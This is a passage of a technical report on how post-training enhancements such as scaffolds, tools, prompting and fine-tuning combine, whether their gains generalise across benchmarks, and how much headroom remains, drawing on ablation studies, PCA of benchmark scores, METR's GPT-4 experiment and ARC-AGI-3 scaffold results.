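### An estimate from guessed overlaps

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate the total gain from all enhancements without such experiments. They did so for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, and published the result as unfinished guesswork to get feedback. The estimate has three steps:

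1. Take the published CEGs of each enhancement and adjust them to what it might achieve on an "average task".
2. Combine the enhancements within each of five categories. Multiply the larger gain by the smaller one raised to a guessed power, where 1 means that the gains multiply fully and 0 means that the smaller one adds nothing.
3. Sort the category totals from largest to smallest and combine them with the formula below.

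In the tools category, for example, the total starts at 8 with WebGPT, a model that learned to use a web browser. RETRO has a gain of 2, but it also works by looking things up, so Lifland and colleagues raised its gain to the power of 0.2. That brings the total to 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9. Toolformer's gain of 7, raised to the power of 0.3, increases the total to 16.

The formula for the categories is

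total CEG = *C*₀ × *C*₁^*M* × *C*₂^(*M*²) × *C*₃^(*M*³) × *C*₄^(*M*⁴),

where *C*₀ is the largest category total and *M* is a constant between 0 and 1. The five totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. Lifland and colleagues chose *M* = 0.6 by intuition and a few spot checks, and regarded values from 0.3 to 0.8 as defensible. The table applies the formula to their totals and adds the growth rates that they calculated.

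| *M* | Total CEG | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the largest category counts) | 169 | – |
| 0.3 | about 1,200 | 4-fold |
| 0.45 | about 5,700 | 6-fold |
| 0.6 | about 45,500 | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | about 2.4 million | 40-fold |
| 1 (the product rule) | about 860 million | – |

The defensible values of *M* give totals that differ by a factor of about 2,000, so the result depends mostly on how much the enhancements overlap, which nobody had measured. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that future work should mostly track benchmark scores instead of CEGs.

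The formula's structure is also a problem, because it discounts a category for being small even if the category doesn't overlap with the others. At *M* = 0.6, tools have an exponent of 0.13, so all the tools together raise the total by a factor of only 1.4, even if they let a model do something that no prompt or scaffold can. The formula also rules out interference between categories, because the total can never fall below the largest category.

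One of the inputs appears to contain an error. The data category jumps from 30 to 134 at an enhancement with a power of 0, which should have left it unchanged. Without the jump, the category would end at 38 instead of 169, and the total at *M* = 0.6 would be about 19,000. An entry may be missing from the table. A gain of 20 with a power of 0.5 would explain the jump exactly, and the document discusses Minerva but doesn't list it.

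### Why the average task exaggerates

The adjustment to an average task causes a different error. Lifland and colleagues estimated that WebGPT has a CEG of about 20 in question answering. They sorted benchmarks into five kinds of task, assumed that the browser helps with two of them, and calculated an average of 20 × 2/5 = 8. Because CEGs multiply, the appropriate average is the geometric mean. A task with no gain has a CEG of 1, so the geometric mean is (20 × 20 × 1 × 1 × 1)^(1/5), or about 3.3.

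The choice of average matters because the next step is to multiply the averages. Suppose one enhancement has a CEG of 20 in mathematics and 1 in translation, and another has the reverse. A model with both has a CEG of 20 on each task. The arithmetic mean is 10.5 for each enhancement, and the product of the two means is about 110, which is more than the model's gain on either task. The geometric mean is about 4.5 for each, and the product is 20, which matches the model's gain on both tasks.

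Correcting WebGPT alone reduces the tools category from 16 to about 10 but lowers the overall total by only about 5%, because tools have a small exponent. The same mistake in a larger category would matter more. Lifland and colleagues say they averaged CEGs inconsistently and sometimes used a rough logarithmic average, so the size of the overall error is unclear.

### LATS and ReAct

Lifland and colleagues had one piece of evidence that enhancements combine well, which came from using ReAct and Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) together. ReAct is a scaffold in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia. LATS tries several possible next steps at each point, rates them and explores the most promising. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, they estimated a CEG of 4 for ReAct and 400 for LATS. The product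 rule gives 1,600 for the combination, and they calculated 1,848. They had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant, so they took this as a reason to choose a higher *M*.

The comparison is not a real test, because LATS was designed as an extension of ReAct. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, report these scores for GPT-3.5 in a later revision:

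| Method | HotpotQA score |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 32% |
| ReAct | 32% |
| LATS with chain-of-thought prompts | 62% |
| LATS with ReAct prompts | 63% |
| LATS with both | 71% |

Lifland and colleagues assumed that a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, so their CEGs of 4, 400 and 1,848 correspond to gains of 9, 39 and 49 points. Davidson and colleagues had also calculated a CEG of 400, from the 39-point difference between ReAct's 32% and the full system's 71%, which is the gain from adding LATS to ReAct. If Lifland and colleagues used the same 39 points, then these and ReAct's own 9 points must add up to the full system's gain, apart from rounding, and the CEGs would multiply because of how they were calculated.

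Another possible explanation is that the 39 points credited to "LATS" already include ReAct. A system that gained 49 points to reach 71% started at 22%, so a gain of 39 points would bring it to 61%, which is close to the score of LATS with ReAct prompts. The last ten points would then have come from adding chain-of-thought prompts.

LATS comes closest to a real test of whether the gains add up. Its score rose from 62% to 71% when it used ReAct as well as chain-of-thought prompts. ReAct alone did no better than a plain prompt, so this looks like a positive interaction. However, LATS switched to ReAct only after feedback from the benchmark showed that its first answer was wrong, so part of the gain may come from making another attempt with a different method.

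The same paper has better evidence about a different pair, tree search and self-reflection. In self-reflection, the model writes down what went wrong after a failed attempt and reads its notes before the next one.

| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Without tree search | 32% | 51% |
| With tree search | 58% | 63% |

Reflection added 19 points without search but only 5 with it. If the gains had added up, the score with both would have been 77%, so the interaction is −14 points. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, search has a CEG of about 54 and reflection about 19. Multiplying these gives about 1,000, but the measured combination has a CEG of only about 120. Zhou and colleagues suggest that search and reflection often fix mistakes on the same questions. The test had only 100 questions, so the interaction has a standard error of roughly 10 points if the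 four scores vary independently. The system with reflection but no search also came from a different research group, so it is not exactly LATS with search removed.

### A full test of three tools

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 with all eight combinations of three tools. The model translated 400 graduate-level theorems from ordinary mathematical English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The tools were feedback from the Lean compiler, a search tool for definitions, and first drafts from a smaller model fine-tuned for Lean. A translation counted as correct if it compiled and two AI judges agreed that it kept the theorem's meaning.

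| Other tools | Without compiler feedback | With compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Drafts | 24.50% | 58.75% |
| Search | 33.00% | 62.00% |
| Drafts and search | 36.00% | 60.50% |

Averaged over the configurations with and without drafts, search added 12.4 points without feedback and 1.2 points with it, an interaction of −11.1 points. Drafts added 3.9 points without feedback but lowered the score by 2.0 points with it, an interaction of −5.9. Search and drafts hardly affected each other. If the three separate gains had added up fully, the combination would have reached 79%. It reached 60.5%, slightly less than feedback alone, but that difference is only three theorems and could easily be chance.

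The scores are too far below 100% for a curve that flattens near the maximum to explain the overlap. Search doubled the odds of a correct translation without feedback or drafts, but raised them by only 3% with feedback. The configuration with no tools was a single attempt without the agent's repeated steps, so it differs from the others in more than its tools. Leaving it out makes little difference, since the interaction between feedback and search is still −9.75 points among the configurations with drafts.

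Zhang and colleagues attribute the overlap to the tools providing similar information. A compiler error often shows that a definition does not exist or has the wrong type, which a search would also show. Drafts may hurt because the model sticks too closely to a poor starting point. Adding search to feedback still reduced the number of compiler runs by 30%. The score gains from two enhancements can therefore overlap almost completely even when one reduces how often the other has to run.

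### A full test of five prompts

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components, each a block of instructions in the prompt: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The main experiment used 100 HotpotQA questions and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. For the smaller model, Liu repeated the most important combinations ten times. The scores in the table measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

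| Components | 8B, one run | 8B, average of ten runs | 70B, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 28.4 | 23.3 | 36.9 |
| Tool use and planning | 20.4 | 22.2 | 39.9 |
| Tool use and memory | 18.0 | 22.7 | 41.2 |
| Tool use and structured reasoning | 21.7 | 21.5 | 39.1 |
| Tool use and reflection | 21.2 | 19.3 | 44.1 |
| All five, if the changes added | −3.9 | 15.8 | 53.6 |
| All five, measured | 21.0 | 17.7 | 37.2 |
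| Difference | +24.9 | +1.9 | −16.4 |

In the larger model, each of the four other components improved tool use by 2 to 7 points, but all of them together added only 0.3 points. Taken at face value, this means the gains overlap very strongly. In the smaller model, every component lowered the score.

The middle column shows why a difference from a single run needs caution. One run of the smaller model gives a difference of +24.9 points, as if the components' harms mostly cancelled out. Over ten runs the difference falls to 1.9, so the harms roughly add. The difference equals the score for all five components, minus the four scores for pairs, plus three times the score for tool use, which was unusually high in the single run. If each score has an independent error of about 4 points, the difference has an error of about 15. The −16.4 for the larger model also comes from a single run and could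 be mostly chance.

The more secure finding is that the full set scored 5.6 points lower than tool use alone in the smaller model, over ten runs (*p* = 0.023). In the larger model, the gap between the full set and the best combination was not statistically significant. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger commercial model, the full set scored 39.8 and tool use alone 39.6. Extra components may therefore do less harm in more capable models, although nobody has repeated the experiment on the strongest ones.

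Liu also concludes that the effects are mostly additive, because a formula with one fixed effect per component explains 92% of the variation among the smaller model's 32 scores. But a calculation from the published scores shows that tool use alone explains 86% of the variation, partly because configurations without it also lacked the command for submitting an answer. The fixed effects of the other four components explain only about 40% of the remaining 14%, and the rest is a mixture of interactions and chance.

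The best combination also depended on the task. On GSM8k, the smaller model solved 22% of the problems with tool use alone, 33% after reflection was added, and 43%, the best result, after structured reasoning was added as well. With all five components, it solved only 24%. These published scores contradict Liu's warning that adding components one at a time would miss the best combination because every single addition to tool use lowers the score.

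## Judging whether the combined gain is general

A combined model that keeps all of its specialists' gains may still be good only at the tasks its developers trained it for. To test whether the gains are more general, researchers can measure how evenly they spread across tasks, check whether scores on different tasks rise together, and try the model on tasks written after its training ended.

### How evenly the gains spread

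Counting improved tasks gives a tiny gain the same weight as a huge one. The effective number of improved tasks avoids this:

*N* = (Σ*g*)²/Σ*g*²,

where *g* is the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on each task. If *n* tasks all have the same CEG, *N* equals *n*, and if only one task improves, *N* is 1. Gains of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 16/6, or about 2.7. The base of the logarithm makes no difference because it cancels out.

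Because the gains are measured in compute, the maximum effective number is easy to interpret. An enhancement with a CEG of 5 on every task would reach that maximum, which equals the number of tasks, and would have the same effect on those tasks as five times the pretraining compute. Taking the logarithm also keeps one very large CEG from outweighing the rest.

In Minerva, adding majority voting to fine-tuning makes the gains larger but less even. With fine-tuning alone, the base-10 logarithms of the CEGs on the four benchmarks are 3.23, 1.83, 0.70 and 0.70, so *N* is 6.45²/14.7, or about 2.8. With majority voting added, they are 6.08, 3.38, 0.78 and 1.08, and *N* falls to about 2.6. The gain rises on every benchmark, but most of the increase is on the two hardest.

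This is a new calculation that Davidson and colleagues did not report, and the published CEGs it uses are doubtful. A combined CEG of 1.2 million on the MATH benchmark is implausibly high, and fine-tuning's CEG of 1,700 may also be inflated. If fine-tuning's CEG were 67, the lower bound from a direct comparison, and voting multiplied it by the same factor as before, *N* would still fall, from 3.3 to 2.8. The drop doesn't depend on the 1,700 figure, but it does depend on the factor for voting.

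*N* does not measure the size of the gains. In the four-domain experiment in ACLArena, if *g* is replaced by the share of each specialist's gain that a combined model kept, averaging weights has an *N* of 3.6 and staged training has 3.3, although averaging kept 53% of the gains on average and staged training kept 65%. *N* is also misleading when some tasks get worse. Three equal gains and one equally large loss give an *N* of 1, the same as a single improved task. An equal loss on all four tasks gives an *N* of 4. Researchers should therefore publish the average gain and any losses alongside *N*.

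An even spread also isn't evidence of transfer. In the invented example from the first section, enhancements A and B together raise four of five tasks by 10 points each, which gives an *N* of 4 (treating points as proportional to the logarithm of the CEG). Enhancement C, trained only on arithmetic, has gains of 16, 8, 8, 8 and 0, which give an *N* of 3.6. A and B therefore look more general than C, although only C's gains transfer. Leaving out the tasks each enhancement was trained for corrects this, since C then has an *N* of 3 and A and B have no gain. Outsiders rarely know enough about a commercial model's training data to make this correction.

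### Whether scores rise together

If one general ability lies behind many tasks, a model that is better at one of them should usually be better at the others. Principal component analysis (PCA) measures how far this is true:

1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale the columns so that every benchmark has the same average and spread.
3. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. This is the first component.
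4. Find the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

The usual summary is the share of total variation that the first component accounts for. If every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same positive correlation *r*, this share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. With five benchmarks, it is 20% if they are uncorrelated and 90% if every correlation is 0.875.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 base models from 21 families. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first principal component of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second gives most weight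 to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

Ruan and colleagues then used the components to predict scores on other tasks. They call the results observational scaling laws because the method uses existing models and requires no new training runs. If *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are a model's values on the three components, its score *p* on a new task is roughly given by

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃.

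They estimated α and the β values from weaker models and checked the formula on stronger ones. Within a model family, the components rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A predicted score can therefore be converted into the training compute a model from a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match it, which is close to the idea behind a CEG.

The same method can predict how much an enhancement will help. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves to models' scores on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K with an ordinary prompt, with chain-of-thought prompting, and with majority voting over five chains of thought. Curves fitted only to models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 predicted stronger models' scores fairly accurately. The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting grew much faster with a model's capability than the benefit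 of voting did. An enhancement's gain on one task can therefore depend on a model's general ability even if the enhancement doesn't help across tasks in general.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounts for about half of the variation, with positive and fairly similar weights on all benchmarks. The second is only slightly larger than random data would produce. It is high for models that are good at operating computers and long tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Many models lack scores on some benchmarks. Epoch AI filled these gaps using results from similar models, which may have made the pattern look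 more regular than it is.

A common factor may have weakened as reasoning models arrived, but the evidence is limited. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. It was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months and 64% after that. The last group has only four models. Random scores for four models on four tests would give the first component about 60% on average, so the 64% is little evidence of a common factor or of its decline. Krakauer also says the data are too few to confirm a second factor.

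### Why a common factor is weak evidence

Much of the common factor comes from larger and newer models being better at almost everything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the figure was only slightly higher for pairs within a subject (0.79) than for pairs across subjects (0.68). But it warns that benchmarks covering many years tend to have higher correlations. GPT-2, from 2019, will score below a 2025 model on any test. The rankings of models released within a few months of each other could vary much more from one benchmark to the next.

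*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Kearns (2026), makes a similar criticism of Ruan and colleagues, arguing that their first component is mostly a stand-in for model size. In his alternative, model size influences several separate abilities, which determine the scores along with measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this approach removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

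The dispute is about post-training enhancements. Pretraining improves almost everything, so a first principal component driven by size and pretraining compute would be just as large even if every enhancement were narrow. A more relevant analysis would take many enhanced versions of one base model, subtract the base model's scores, and apply PCA to the gains. A large first component would then mean that enhancements that help with one task usually help with the others too.

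Even that would not distinguish transfer from coverage. Suppose a company trains its models in five fields, with no transfer between them, and spends more on all five each year. If every field improves by 5 points a year, the first component accounts for all of the variation between the company's models. But if the company stopped paying for training in one field, that field's score would stop rising while the other four kept rising.

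Epoch AI describes these two possibilities as a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs many tasks, and a "contingent" world, where developers work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and long tasks and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect.

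Developers can prepare a model for many benchmarks even during pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to score the whole collection. The highest-scoring documents are only moderately similar to the benchmark questions, so they aren't copies. But a model pretrained on the selected text could improve on all the target benchmarks together without improving as much on other tasks.

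### Training on the test task

A model can do well on a benchmark because its developers trained it on similar questions, even if it has never seen the benchmark questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from training on the test questions, which is cheating. Training on similar questions is common, often useful and perhaps unavoidable.

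To measure its effect, they compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices in pretraining. They fitted the formula

*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*,

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is pretraining compute, *c* is the point at which accuracy starts to rise, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

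Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same relevant data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant. The older models gained far more from this training, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material. Fine-tuning only the older models on the same data gave them a similar lead over their original versions, and that lead also disappeared when both versions were trained further.

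Newer models had no obvious advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in their usual form, but they pulled ahead when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote these as multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU. The questions were the same in both versions, so the lead is easier to explain by a better grasp of multiple-choice tests than by memorised questions.

A larger study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), tested 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning each model separately on each benchmark's own training examples. It measured agreement between the benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks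 agreed on an average of 76% of pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after.

The first component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86% after fine-tuning, and to 93% among the Qwen models alone. This supports the deep world less than it appears to, because Zhang and colleagues tested each of their 1,464 fine-tuned models only on the benchmark it had been fine-tuned for. They found that some starting models have more potential than others on almost any task, and that this potential tends to rise with pretraining compute. They did not find that fine-tuning for one benchmark improves scores on the others. The smaller share before fine-tuning may mean that many differences between released models come from uneven preparation, which would make those differences narrow.

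A similar correction removes much of the apparent benefit of reasoning training in some small mathematics models. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math with versions that other groups had fine-tuned. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then gave every model, including the original, two stages of practice:

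1. Reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer, which taught the model the format of the task.
2. Reinforcement learning on the benchmark's questions without their answers. The model answered each question several times, and attempts that matched the most common answer earned the reward.

Afterwards, the original model scored nearly as well as most of the others. In a separate check, training on half of the MATH500 problems improved scores on the other half almost as much, so the model had not simply memorized the answers to particular problems.

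Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the second stage is itself an enhancement that could teach a model to reason more reliably. But it does show that a method that needs very few resources and no answer key can produce most of a gain that other groups had attributed to more elaborate training. One kind of model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a clear lead. Its versions learned from the worked solutions of a much stronger model.

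### Tasks written after training

New questions prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but it may still have trained on similar questions. For instance, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination has new problems every year, but developers train models heavily on competition mathematics. A test of general ability therefore needs unfamiliar kinds of tasks as well as new questions.

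Suppose an enhancement raises a model's score from 50% to 70% on an old test, from 50% to 62% on a newly written test of the same kind and difficulty, and from 50% to 53% on an unfamiliar kind of task. About 8 of the 20 points gained on the old test may then come from questions the model had already seen. Another 9 depend on familiarity with that kind of task, and only 3 are a candidate for a general gain. The model must take all three tests both with and without the enhancement, since a low score on a new test may only mean that the test is hard.

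Checks for copied questions are now thorough. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Such a check can find overlap between particular tasks, but it can't show that the model is new to the kind of work being tested, which in this case included customer service and command-line work.

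Kearns cites several studies, including one from 2025, in which small changes to familiar questions, such as rewording them or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores substantially. The gap between results on held-out puzzles and outside benchmarks in *ArgGYM* suggests that larger changes can affect scores too.

Zhang and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and scientific papers, all from 2025. None of their models could have seen this text, because all of the models were older. They ranked the models by how well they predicted the text. This ranking agreed closely with the rankings on benchmarks after fine-tuning for base models (an average τ of 0.78), but less closely for models that had already learned to follow instructions (0.51).

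Zhang and colleagues explain that instruction training tends to raise benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text. Testing how well a model predicts new text is therefore a useful way to check whether gains from pretraining are general, but a poor way to check gains from post-training. A model that has learned to write helpful answers may be more capable overall even if it predicts the text of an encyclopedia less well.

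A private test has similar limits. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but developers can still train on published examples or on similar tasks they build themselves. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret. Tests that leading models do badly on may also attract more attention than equally new tests they do well on, which would make generalisation look worse than it is.

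An unfamiliar task can also make a model look less capable than it is. Wang and Heckel tested models on diagnosing patients from their history, examinations and laboratory results. Base models scored poorly at first, but after the two stages of practice their accuracy was comparable to that of doctors. A low score on a new task therefore suggests that an ability did not transfer automatically, but the model may still have the knowledge the task requires.

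### Many narrow gains or general ability

Wang and Heckel's results are among the best recent evidence that the combined gain consists of many narrow ones, because a 27-point improvement almost disappeared once the original model had some practice. The market for training environments fits this view, since developers buy separate environments for finance, law and biology. They would have less reason to do so if practice in a few fields made models better at everything. Epoch AI considers these purchases stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is, but adds that developers might buy the environments even if reinforcement learning generalised very well.

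However, task familiarity can't easily explain some gains, such as the better software engineering that followed Ritchie and colleagues' training on office work. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) found almost no relationship between how closely training data resembled a test and how much the training helped. The correlation was 0.112 and not statistically significant, so similarity accounted for about 1% of the variation. But the measure compared the meaning of the texts, and tasks on different subjects can require the same procedure. The result is therefore evidence against a simple link between subject and gain, but not against narrow gains in general.

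The argument that varied training produces general gains depends on such shared procedures. A model trained in many fields may learn habits that earn rewards in all of them, such as checking its work. Ritchie and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. Hou and colleagues found a link between more varied mathematics solutions and better general reasoning, which is consistent with this explanation. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI add that developers are extending reasoning training to tasks whose answers are hard to check. They cite OpenAI's work for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which involved general techniques for such tasks.

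None of these studies isolates variety as the cause. Ritchie and colleagues had no control group, and Hou and colleagues increased the amount of data along with the number of methods. Yu and colleagues held the amount fixed and found weak evidence against variety. Ho and Berg expect the benefits of reasoning to spread but remain larger where answers are easy to check. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing with o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

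The two views imply different results on fields left out of training. Researchers could train copies of one model on 2, 8 and 32 fields, with the same total number of examples and the same compute, and test them all on ten other fields. Scores on those ten should rise with the number of training fields if variety produces general gains, and stay roughly flat if the gains are narrow. Repeating the experiment with several random selections of fields would keep one unusually useful field from skewing the result.

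Many narrow gains could still add up to a very broad one. Steve Newman, quoted by Epoch AI, calls it a "trillion dollar" question how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", that is, training on so many kinds of task that few remain unfamiliar. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle. But in a contingent world, where developers would have to pay for each improvement separately, models would keep getting better at most things only while investment continued to grow.

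## Estimating how much improvement is left

Headroom is how much a base model could improve through further enhancements. It can't be measured directly, because it depends partly on methods not yet invented. Researchers can estimate it by adding enhancements to a finished model and recording the gain, or by checking how often the model already solves problems that it usually gets wrong. The estimates vary greatly between tasks, and researchers disagree about whether the base model limits what enhancements can add.

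### METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure how much further it could improve GPT-4 after OpenAI's own post-training. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, rough numerical estimates and hard science questions, then ran increasingly elaborate agents on them.

| Agent | Success rate (95% interval) |
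|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model in a simple scaffold | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training, in the same scaffold | 30% (±6) |
| The same model with METR's additions | 38% (±6) |

OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR revised the prompts, added more tools, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight actions that GPT-4 proposed at each step. Together these changes raised the score by 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent, but it still expected substantial room for improvement.

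A gain that is not statistically significant may still be large. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the data are consistent with a true gain of anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

METR gave reasons its estimates could be too high. It chose tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents and left out some task families in which a similar agent never succeeded, so the test may exaggerate the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which could probably have scored higher than 5%.

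There are also reasons to think the estimates are too low. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which did not offer reinforcement learning, and METR did not try obvious methods such as training on human demonstrations. Dangerous tasks may also be further from what OpenAI had already optimised for, which would leave more easy improvements. Later events support the view that the estimates are too low. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, then a base model released two months after METR's experiment had room to improve by far more than 8 points. METR had measured what a capable outside group could add with the methods of the time.

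The pooled score shows how large the gain is but not how broad. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weight, programming and computer systems 36%, cybersecurity 2% and AI research 1%. A rise of 8 points could come from gains of 8 points in every family, 13 points in question answering and reasoning alone, or 22 points in programming and computer systems alone. Even a perfect score on the two cybersecurity tasks could have added only about 2 points.

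### Scaffolds and heavily trained models

A scaffold can still add a lot to a leading model, even though these models now go through much more post-training than GPT-4 did. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the product of years of large-scale work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, yet its score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the scaffold. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at each setting for how long the model thinks.

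| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter scaffold | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories into summaries. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 for the Standard run.

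OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while cutting its output to about a sixth of what it had been. Without these settings, the model had to work out the game again before every action, and it could no longer see its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

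These gaps are a poor measure of how much improvement is left. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses both settings in its own products, so the Provider Adapter mostly removes a handicap. People who use the model through those products already get most of the benefit. The gaps do show how badly a test can understate a model's ability when the scaffold doesn't suit it. At a score of 99.9%, the benchmark also can't measure any further improvement. Puzzle games are also only one kind of task.

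When the model and the scaffold change together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard scaffold. With the same scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%. Changing the model therefore added 55 points, and the Provider Adapter added another 36 at the same effort setting.

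On long software tasks, more elaborate scaffolds made little difference. METR (2026) compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code did better than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, about what chance would predict. With GPT-5, Codex did better in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tasks require an agent to work alone.

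More capable models do not always depend less on their scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting data that they would depend less, then tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5. Excluding runs spoiled by a software fault raised the gap to 22 points for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models.

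These gaps are probably somewhat inflated, because the best of three noisy scores always exceeds the worst. One scaffold also had different browsing tools, so the comparison did not isolate the scaffold's structure. Starace switched off extended reasoning in every model, and the results might differ with it on.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard with results for 18 models. On GAIA, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. On a test of scientific programming, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code helped consistently. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 100. Gundlach and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how much room for improvement remains, because the data cover too short a period and too few scaffolds. A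 large difference between two scaffolds shows that the worse one leaves ability unused, but not how close the better one is to the limit.

### The view that post-training elicits existing abilities

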